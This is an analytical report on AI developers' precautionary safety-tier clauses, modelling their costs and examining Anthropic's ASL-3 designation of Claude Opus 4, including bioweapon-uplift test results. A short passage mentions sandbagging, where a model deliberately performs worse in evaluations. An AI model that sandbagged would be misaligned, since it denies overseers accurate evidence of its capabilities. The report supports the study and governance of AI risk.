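# Do precautionary "treat it as the higher tier" clauses constrain AI developers only when the higher-tier safeguards are already built?

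## What the clauses say and what is disputed

Some AI developers have promised to protect a model as if it were dangerous whenever they cannot show that it is not. Critics say the developers act on this promise only once they have built the protections, when doing so is little burden and lets them avoid deciding whether the model is dangerous. Defenders reply that the protections were ready because the developers knew the promise would soon apply.

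The promises appear in safety frameworks, which developers began publishing in 2023. A safety framework is a policy that links what a model can do to the protections it must have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and credited the idea to METR, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Meta also has a framework.

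A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025) sets one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic compares what such people, given funding and up to a year, could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has a close counterpart for biological and chemical weapons, with the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

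A tier is a level in a framework together with the safeguards that go with it. Safeguards are protections against misuse, theft of the model or harmful actions by the model itself. Anthropic numbers its tiers, starting with ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) as the baseline, followed by ASL-3 and then ASL-4. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical covers abilities that open a qualitatively new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

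No test measures a threshold of this kind directly, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. Developers rely instead on proxies, which are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. A model that fails a written exam on laboratory technique probably could not coach a novice through building a weapon, but a pass does not show that the novice would succeed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, likewise states that some evaluations help to rule out a threshold but that passing them does not mean a model has reached it. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

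A developer can go for some time without being able to either clear a model or find it dangerous. Ruling a model out of a higher tier means showing with enough confidence that it is below the tier's threshold. A default-to-higher-tier clause ("the default") requires a developer to handle any model it has not ruled out as if the model belonged in the higher tier. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it announces such handling without finding that the model crossed the threshold.

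Critics claim that the default constrains a developer only when the higher-tier safeguards already exist. This report calls that claim the readiness thesis, a term not used in the dispute itself. Here, a clause constrains a developer if it makes the developer accept a burden or delay that it would not have accepted otherwise. The critics argue that a developer will make the precautionary designation when the safeguards are finished, because it then only has to run them. If the safeguards are missing, the designation would hold up a launch or stop a training run, and the critics expect the developer to conclude that it can rule the threshold out after all, or to rewrite the rule. The thesis sounds slightly odd because it says the clause constrains developers only when complying is relatively easy. The critics add that a designation also benefits the developer, because nobody then has to state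 in public that the company has built something able to help with a bioweapon.

Defenders argue that the clauses constrain developers before the designation. A company that expects to lose the ability to rule out a threshold within a year has to start building safeguards now, so it has done most of the work by the day of the designation. If that is right, an effective clause would leave little work to do at designation. The two sides therefore agree about much of what an observer sees on launch day, but they disagree about whether the developer would have built the same safeguards, as early, without the precautionary default. Cases in which the next tier was undefined or unfinished carry more weight on this question, because the developer had not yet done the work.

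### The parts of a default

A precautionary clause has a trigger, a consequence, a fallback and an exit. The trigger is the state of the evidence that activates the clause. The clause may apply when the developer finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it probably has, or cannot rule it out. The consequence is a set of safeguards that must be in place before a given step, such as public release, internal use or further training. The fallback is what the framework requires when those safeguards are unavailable, such as a halt or interim measures. The exit is how the designation ends. A developer can write a demanding trigger and undo most of its effect with a weak fallback, so the wording of any single part shows little about how much the clause constrains the developer.

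Anthropic has revised its text since spring 2025, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its own. Anthropic (2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, from February 2026 and three smaller revisions after it, the latest being version 3.3 of 26 May 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's reason, which is that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the planned update will connect safeguards across training and deployment.

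The existing tiers stayed in use meanwhile. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, is still based on the Preparedness Framework. On 5 November, OpenAI rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### What sets the default off

Anthropic's 2025 trigger puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe enough for the lower tier. The company first checks whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. If so, it runs a comprehensive assessment to try to show that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques outsiders could apply after training.

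To make that showing, Anthropic must do four things. It must make a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and most consequential ways of doing harm with the model, and it must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must also demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources, working on a version without safety training, cannot get sufficiently useful results from it. Finally, it must informally forecast whether more training or better techniques will improve the results before the next round of tests.

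If the company decides that the model is "sufficiently below" the thresholds, ASL-2 continues to apply. If it cannot show this, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An ambiguous test result or a threat that nobody has mapped is enough to trigger this commitment, even without positive evidence of danger. Anthropic introduced the commitment in version 2.0, in October 2024, when it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold.

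In a footnote to the 2025 text, Anthropic expects a "substantial period" in which it cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction", although its models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, and says it will therefore "choose" to implement the safeguards. "Choose" fits poorly with the word "will" in the main text. The choice is probably about what counts as satisfactory. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make that judgment and report their decision to the board and to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company that would pay for the safeguards therefore also decides whether its own evidence is good enough to do without them.

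OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead requires the safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Every covered model goes through automated tests with preset scores that indicate it *may* have reached one. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the results with other evidence about the model. The group can determine that the model crossed the threshold, determine that it did not, or ask for deeper research. This list of options is open-ended, but it includes none for a model that the group can neither show to have crossed the threshold nor rule out. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may overrule the group. A board committee can review such decisions, and the board may reverse them.

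Elsewhere in the same text the trigger is looser. OpenAI undertakes to start work on the safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination. This is a duty to prepare the safeguards, not to apply them, but it is the closest thing in the framework to the mechanism the defenders rely on. For the Critical tier, OpenAI goes further and asks for extra safeguards during development on models that have reached that level or that it forecasts will reach it, so a forecast alone can trigger the rule.

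Apart from that passage, precautionary designation at OpenAI is more a practice than a rule. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It gives this past practice as an example of how it applies "appropriate safety margins". This commits OpenAI to some margin but doesn't specify how it will treat the next model. OpenAI used the same wording on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities "under our Preparedness Framework" in a forthcoming model called Astra.

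A practice may still constrain a company if its staff plan around it and outsiders come to expect it. But OpenAI could drop this one without amending anything. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman made a related complaint about the 2025 text. He thought it was clearly better than its predecessor, but said its safeguards sections set no level of assurance for OpenAI to meet, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

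### Models that nobody has fully tested

Neither company's 2025 text applies its precautionary rule first to models that have not been examined. Anthropic defines "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated gains from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic considers further testing unnecessary for a model below both thresholds, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may order it. The glossary suggests a stricter rule, describing ASL-3 as the standard for a model that Anthropic cannot certify as suitable for ASL-2, but the procedure in the body of the policy has no step at which an untested minor update could fail.

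OpenAI applies its framework to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. A new model distilled or fine-tuned from one that OpenAI found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a default for inadequate testing is its rule on sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. Evaluators must then work around the problem or use a conservative upper bound on the model's results.

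A developer can therefore quietly avoid the default by classing a model as a modest update, since it then never has to rule anything out. Anthropic's six-month limit narrows this gap somewhat because it is based on calendar time, not on how the company rates its own progress.

### Which safeguards, and before which step

Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for two sets of ASL-3 safeguards for the weapons threshold described above. The deployment standard concerns misuse. Attackers with realistic resources must be highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and the company must quickly find and block new ways around its defences. The security standard concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and similar attackers, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected the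 security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Most of this substantial effort comes before any designation, which is consistent with the defenders' account, but also with a company that wanted to guard its most valuable asset anyway.

A lower threshold for automated AI research is reached when a model can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At that point Anthropic has to meet only the security standard and make a written case that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

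Under the Anthropic default, the company must run another assessment while it upgrades a model to ASL-3, to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic must therefore rule out the need for ASL-4 just after failing to rule out the need for ASL-3. By February 2026, it was reporting that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its lower AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like.

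OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model externally, and security controls while it develops one. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards throughout development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A precautionary High designation can therefore delay a launch, while a Critical one can affect training, where a delay also holds up every later model that builds on the work.

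OpenAI's practice has since expanded beyond this scheme. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to outside customers.

### When the safeguards are not there

The readiness thesis stands or falls on the fallback, since that is the part a developer meets when it has nothing finished to apply.

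| Developer and text | Date | If the higher tier's safeguards are missing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2, ASL-3 | 14 May 2025 | Interim measures giving the same assurance; failing those, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | Interim measures, then restriction |
| Anthropic, note on version 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it | Discretion |
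| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High, release | 15 April 2025 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Restriction |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High, development | 15 April 2025 | Security controls required, with no fallback for their absence | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | 15 April 2025 | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Halt |
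| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | No deployment unless further measures bring the risk down to an acceptable level | Restriction |

In the 2025 texts, the clause that is easier to trigger has the milder fallback. Anthropic's default applies whenever the company cannot show that a model does not need the higher tier, and its first resort is a faster or simpler substitute for the missing safeguard. OpenAI's Critical tier has the harshest fallback in the table, but a model is formally subject to it only on reaching the threshold. If OpenAI designated a model as Critical on suspicion, it would therefore accept a burden that its written rule does not yet clearly impose. If the readiness thesis is right, precautionary designations should be rarest at this tier.

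Under the restriction at High, a developer may still release on schedule, though less widely than it planned. When the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend different deployment conditions, such as a narrower group of users, and OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the default constrained the developer.

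### How a designation ends

Neither company's 2025 text sets out a procedure for lifting a precautionary designation. Anthropic reviews its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but the review covers whether the safeguards are still suitable, not whether the model needed them. Both texts do imply that a designation could be lifted. Anthropic may assess existing models as well as new ones, so it could retest a designated model, show that the model does not need ASL-3 safeguards, which it failed to show before, and return the model to ASL-2. OpenAI's group could likewise order deeper research and then conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

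A developer has little reason to retest once the safeguards are running. A successful retest would save some running costs, but a failed one might produce the finding that the company had used the designation to postpone. A designation can also end when later evidence leads the developer to conclude that the model does meet the threshold, as OpenAI decided about Astra in September 2026. The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 to track the danger more closely. Such a revision may be sound and still change which models the company can rule out.

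### Lowering safeguards because a rival has none

Marginal-risk clauses let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model without them. The reasoning is that attackers could use the rival's model instead, so the developer's safeguards reduce total risk by less, and perhaps by very little.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Three conditions then apply:

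- OpenAI must assess that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI gives the avoidance of a "race to the bottom on safety" as the reason.

Anthropic's version, in a footnote to the 2025 policy, is looser in that a rival need only be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures, provided that this poses a serious risk for the world. Anthropic also does not promise to stay ahead of the rival's protections. The version is stricter in that Anthropic must, in exchange, acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

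These clauses work against the default, but as written the default is easier to trigger. Doubt about its own model is enough for Anthropic to move up a tier, and OpenAI has also moved up on doubt in practice. To move down under the marginal-risk clause, OpenAI needs confirmed knowledge of another developer's model, which is harder to get than knowledge of its own. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments as one factor in its ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to that step, so a rival's carelessness could lower the standard there without any public acknowledgement.

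At the end of November 2026 OpenAI proposed a common rule that would ease this pressure. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, all leading developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. But to stop short of a threshold, a developer would still have to know how close its model was to it, and developers resort to the precautionary default when they cannot establish this.

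## Why the cost of safeguards might decide when the default is used

How well a developer can know whether a model is dangerous depends partly on how much staff and time it puts into testing. Safeguards take far more of both unless the developer already has them. A company with an ambiguous test result can therefore compare the resources needed for more testing with those needed for safeguards, and the readiness thesis is a claim about how that comparison affects its decision.

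The argument has three premises:

1. Higher-tier safeguards cost little to apply once they exist and a great deal when they don't, mostly because the developer has to hold back a model while it builds them.
2. For some time the evidence about a model supports more than one conclusion, and the developer itself decides which one to draw.
3. As long as the evidence allows it, the developer takes the cheaper course.

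If all three hold, a developer will make a precautionary designation sooner when the safeguards are ready than when they are not. This is the weak form of the thesis, and it does not require bad faith, because a company with finished safeguards may sensibly use them and skip months of testing.

The strong form of the critics' claim is that the clause never makes a developer bear a large cost. This form needs a fourth premise, that a developer with no discretion left finds it cheaper to rewrite or break the rule than to comply before its safeguards are finished. Someone who accepts only the weak form can still expect the clause to stop a launch when the test results are bad enough.

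The second premise is probably the safest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. The third premise is more doubtful and is useful mainly as a worst case, because it leaves out employees who believe in the policy and would follow it at some expense.

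### An illustrative calculation

Let C be the total cost of the higher tier, including any delay, e the cost of trying to rule out that a model needs that tier, and q the chance that this attempt succeeds. A developer that applies the higher tier without testing pays C. A developer that tests first pays e, plus C if the attempt fails, so its expected cost is e + (1 − q)C. Skipping the test is cheaper when C < e + (1 − q)C, which simplifies to C < e/q.

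Suppose that e = 5 and q = 0.6. The break-even point is then 5/0.6, or about 8.3. All the numbers in this example are invented and have no unit.

| Higher-tier safeguards | C | Cost of designating at once | Expected cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 2 | 2 | 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.8 |
| Unbuilt | 32 | 32 | 5 + 0.4 × 32 = 17.8 |

Two developers with the same model and the same evidence would therefore behave differently. The one that has already built the higher-tier safeguards would place the model in the higher tier at once, while the other would test first, with a 60 per cent chance of being able to announce that the model belongs in the lower tier.

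In practice, e and q change as models improve. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea behind these policies, describes the available tests in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. The default extends this promise to models that might have the capability.

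In Karnofsky's account, the cheapest tests ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. The most expensive include experiments in which people try laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps of making a weapon but use a harmless substitute. A cheap test can rule out the higher tier only for a model that does badly on it. Once models do well, the developer has to run the expensive experiments and is less likely to get a reassuring result, so e rises and q falls. With e = 10 and q = 0.25, the break-even point is 40. Even the unprepared developer would then do slightly better to designate at once, at a cost of 32, compared with 34 for testing first.

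A developer may start designating models as higher-tier because the evidence has become harder to get, even if its safeguards haven't changed. But safeguards also tend to improve over the same months, so it is hard to tell from the date of a designation which of the two caused it.

Karnofsky also thinks nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. If a developer insisted on certainty, q would be zero and it would have to designate every model. So it accepts a lower standard of evidence, and an unprepared developer gains more from a lenient standard. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 by accepting weaker evidence would save 3.2 if the safeguards were unbuilt, but nothing if they were ready, because the developer would not be testing at all.

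Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that competition pushes developers to avoid honest assessments "in plausibly deniable ways". Their essay appeared in a series from MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. They expect honest estimates of the total risk to put off investors and alarm policymakers, a broader motive than avoiding the cost of one tier's safeguards.

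Collman and colleagues also note that under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could investigate and overrule a test that wrongly indicated danger, but had no way of noticing one that wrongly indicated safety. The calculation shows why an unprepared developer would keep testing after a result that indicated danger. After one failed attempt to clear the model, a second costs it 17.8 on average, against 32 for complying. If it plans from the start to allow itself two attempts, its expected cost falls to about 12.1 and its chance of clearing the model rises to 84 per cent. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which is too generous because a model that fails once is more likely to be dangerous. The prepared developer has no such reason to keep testing.

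### What it costs to break the rule

In the example so far, the developer always complies in the end. Let r be the cost of revising or breaking the policy instead. A developer that only minimises cost complies when C is at most r and otherwise abandons the rule. When its tests fail, the unprepared developer would have to pay 32 for the higher tier, so it complies if r = 40 but abandons the rule if r = 20. The strong thesis therefore amounts to the claim that r is small compared with the cost of unbuilt safeguards.

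It is unlikely to be close to zero. With r = 4, a developer would do better to drop the rule at once than to test first, which would cost 6.6 on average. Developers do pay for serious tests, although they may also want the results for customers or regulators.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, has since come close to the strong thesis. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he does not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If a company made the commitment only to look good, he expects that "at the point where it would clearly bite, it will likely simply be abandoned". Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026).

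A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected to the word "commitment". The commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time, because the pause really depends on whether its leaders think it is a good idea. Karnofsky's post had already addressed this point. He wrote that he had needed about a year to get one such revision through, and that he did not think "we can revise anytime" was remotely accurate. A year of internal work is a serious obstacle to a rewrite in the week before a launch, but much less of one to a developer that sees an expensive tier coming and starts early.

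Reputation probably makes up most of r. Karnofsky originally hoped that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own published standard. Williams and Freund similarly thought that Anthropic's promise to pause had given it more to lose, because deploying a model without adequate protections would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators.

California's SB 53 gives developers some financial reason to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a leading developer, a fine of that size is surely much less than the cost of delaying a major model. The law also penalises only breaches of the current framework, so a company that revises the text first may avoid a fine.

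Escape clauses, such as the marginal-risk clauses, lower r by making it legitimate to depart from the rule. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR tried to keep r high by letting a developer continue only if it found the risk from other companies unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

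Such an admission would hurt a developer if anyone reacted to it. Karnofsky now doubts that anyone would, and worries that other developers would learn that they can drop inconvenient commitments without consequences. According to Williams and Freund, a company relying on an escape clause also has a reason to claim that its model adds little to the total risk, even when it adds a lot.

### Building before the day comes

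Defenders reply that C is not fixed, because building safeguards early lowers it before the default is needed. METR made this argument in 2023, describing a policy of this kind as committing a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep building more capable models. Karnofsky's primer describes how a company that expects a dangerous capability within a certain number of years works backwards to the staff and security it will need by then. The primer also suggests a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because nobody can release a powerful model without them.

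Anthropic gave the same reasoning when it published its first policy. It acknowledged that the policy implied a pause if safety work fell behind, but thought this would give the company a direct incentive to solve the safety problems. In remarks for the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic said that its security team and several others had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, justifies setting thresholds in advance partly on the ground that severe risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address.

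The example can include early building if the cost of 32 consists of 12 for building the safeguards, 18 for the resulting delay and 2 for running them. A developer that builds in advance avoids the delay and pays 14. If it waits, and would comply in the end, it expects to pay 17.8. So it builds early if it is sure such a model is coming.

Early building also depends on r, the cost of breaking the rule, because a developer has little reason to prepare if that cost is low. With r = 20, waiting costs 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13, which is less than the 14 for building early. The costs are equal at r = 22.5, and above that the developer builds early. When r is between 22.5 and 32, it does so even though it would have broken the rule if it had been unprepared when the clause applied. The clause can therefore have a large effect on a company that would never have accepted the full cost of complying late.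 This somewhat weakens the strong thesis, because preparation can be worthwhile even when the developer could break its promise.

Supporters of these policies have differed over how high r must be. *RSPs are pauses done right* presents the policies as making further scaling depend on test results. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano credits them with making protective work urgent and making a pause more likely if that work is late. Karnofsky never saw a substantial voluntary pause as a core goal. In the example, anyone who counts on a pause needs r to be at least 32, while 22.5 is enough for anyone who counts only on preparation.

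Developers can prepare for the delay as well as for the safeguards. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. This would have lowered C by making a pause easier to bear, even where nobody yet knew how to build the safeguards. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for later removing the promise, noting that no other framework they reviewed had contained one. The lack of such promises is a problem for the early-building reply, which works best when the developer can finish the safeguards in time. Karnofsky himself later concluded that such policies motivate a company well only when the target is ambitious but achievable.

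### Why ready safeguards fit both accounts

Suppose a developer designates a model and turns on finished safeguards the same day. Defenders would say it spent 12 in advance because it expected the clause to apply. Critics would say it spent the 12 for other reasons, such as protecting its models from thieves, and then used the default because that cost only 2 more. An outsider would see the same events in the same order either way, so they couldn't tell from those events which explanation is right.

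More designations of this kind would not show whether the clause constrains developers who lack safeguards, because developers may wait until their safeguards are ready before they designate a model. Cases where the clause fails are harder to find. A company that lacks safeguards and persuades itself that its model is safe enough releases it in the lower tier, and its announcement looks like one for a model that really is safe enough.

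### Four tests

One way to test whether the clause led a company to build safeguards is to look at when and why the work began. If the defenders are right, it began well before any model met the trigger, and the company's plans referred to the clause's requirements. Most evidence about motives comes from the developers themselves, but the type of safeguard is also evidence. Security against theft is weak evidence that the clause mattered, since a company might well pay for it anyway. Filters that block dangerous biology questions are stronger evidence, because they also block some legitimate ones, and Karnofsky lists customer complaints and requests for exemptions among the work they create. A company is less likely to have built those filters for commercial reasons, though it may have feared a scandal or regulation.

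If the weak form is right, a developer will treat similar models differently when the available safeguards differ. Successive models make a poor comparison because the later one is usually more capable, which makes the higher tier harder to rule out. A better comparison is between two kinds of danger in the same period, when the company has finished safeguards for only one. Models with public weights offer another comparison. Anyone can remove the protections from such a model, as Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer, so meeting the higher tier may mean giving up the release. A difference in treatment would support the weak form but would not show that r is small.

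Testing the strong form mainly requires knowing what the developer did when a model met the trigger and the safeguards were missing. If it halted or delayed the model, r was at least as large as the cost it accepted, unless it would have waited anyway, perhaps because customers or a government had objected. A single clear case of costly compliance would refute the claim that the clause never imposes a large cost. If the developer did more testing and concluded that the model was below the threshold, the case is ambiguous, because that conclusion may have been correct. Interim measures need closer examination because they may give the same protection sooner or simply make a weaker standard look like compliance.

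The last test is whether the developer changed the standard to fit the safeguards it already had. Redefining the higher tier lowers C as effectively as building the safeguards, but adds no protection. A revision can be legitimate, because a developer may learn that a safeguard is useless or that a better one exists. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification, and concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless developers publish a log of changes with their reasons. A revision is more suspicious if it comes shortly before a designation and lowers the requirement to the level of existing protections. But many companies promise only to develop safeguards, without specifying them in advance, so they can fit the standard to whatever they have built without amending the text.

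## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's third safety level, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the safeguards of the higher tier, ASL-3. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 the same day. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready at launch, as both critics and defenders of the default would have predicted. The timing of Anthropic's work on them and its changes to the security requirements eight days before launch are more useful evidence.

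### From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a note accompanying version 2.0 of its policy that its teams were "currently developing and building" the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. The design had four layers: access controls for vetted users, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections). Many of the planned security measures were already in place.

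In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, having judged it far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice. But the model had improved on some proxy tests for biological weapons, and the company expected its successors to come near the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, the company decided after the Sonnet 3.7 launch to apply the enhanced protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections in place before the policy might require them and expected to need time to refine them. Before launching Opus 4, it tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 and offered outside researchers rewards for jailbreaks that defeated them.

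On this account, Anthropic chose the higher tier before it had the final test results for Opus 4. In the model's system card, a document on its testing and safety, Anthropic reverses the order, writing that its failure to rule out ASL-3 "led to our precautionary decision". Both accounts may be accurate if the company made a plan in the spring and the tests later confirmed it. But the order affects whether the clause constrained Anthropic. If the test results triggered the clause, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, whereas an earlier decision was voluntary.

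The launch announcement doesn't make clear whether the policy required ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic restated the precautionary default there as a requirement, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that it "proactively decided" to launch the model under ASL-3 and that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It was still evaluating the model at launch and kept the option of returning it to ASL-2. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more worried in an interview with TIME. He said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, according to Obsolete's launch-day article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

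In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic does not mention delaying any release until the safeguards were ready. It may have delayed one without announcing it, but it had been building the safeguards for at least seven months and had no obvious need to.

### What the tests found

For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on tests that could show the model had not reached a threshold, but it also ran a trial with human participants. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

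Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. All participants made critical errors.

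Anthropic expressed the result as uplift, the assisted score divided by the control score. It had concluded beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered this too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. A developer that wanted to avoid the higher tier could have presented the same number as a pass. Anthropic was cautious, but it also had less reason to argue for the lower tier because its safeguards were finished.

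The trial was too imprecise to settle the matter alone. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points around both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If that margin is the plausible range for the control group's average, the uplift from Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.7 to more than 5. The trial could also hardly have confirmed that the threshold had been crossed, because with the control group at 25 per cent, even perfect plans from the assisted group would have given an uplift of only 4.

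Other tests measured the models' knowledge and their ability to complete technical tasks without a human participant.

| Test | Marks Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Rules out ASL-3 below 0.50; indicates it above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same marks | 0.72 | 0.635 |
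| 33 questions on biological weapons | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | Concern if a complete, workable design evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Concern at or above human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

The virology tasks gave the clearest grounds for doubt about Opus 4, which exceeded the upper mark on one task. They also complicate the decision on Sonnet 4, which scored between the two marks on both tasks, a range Anthropic had reserved for models that needed more evaluation. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the upper mark, but to rule a model out, a developer has to show that it is below the lower one.

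Some of the other tests no longer distinguished between the models. Anthropic considered the test of virology questions with images saturated because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1 per cent. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable.

Anthropic therefore also relied on specialists' judgment. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They saw smaller improvements in Sonnet 4 and didn't think it would significantly increase harm. Both models still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

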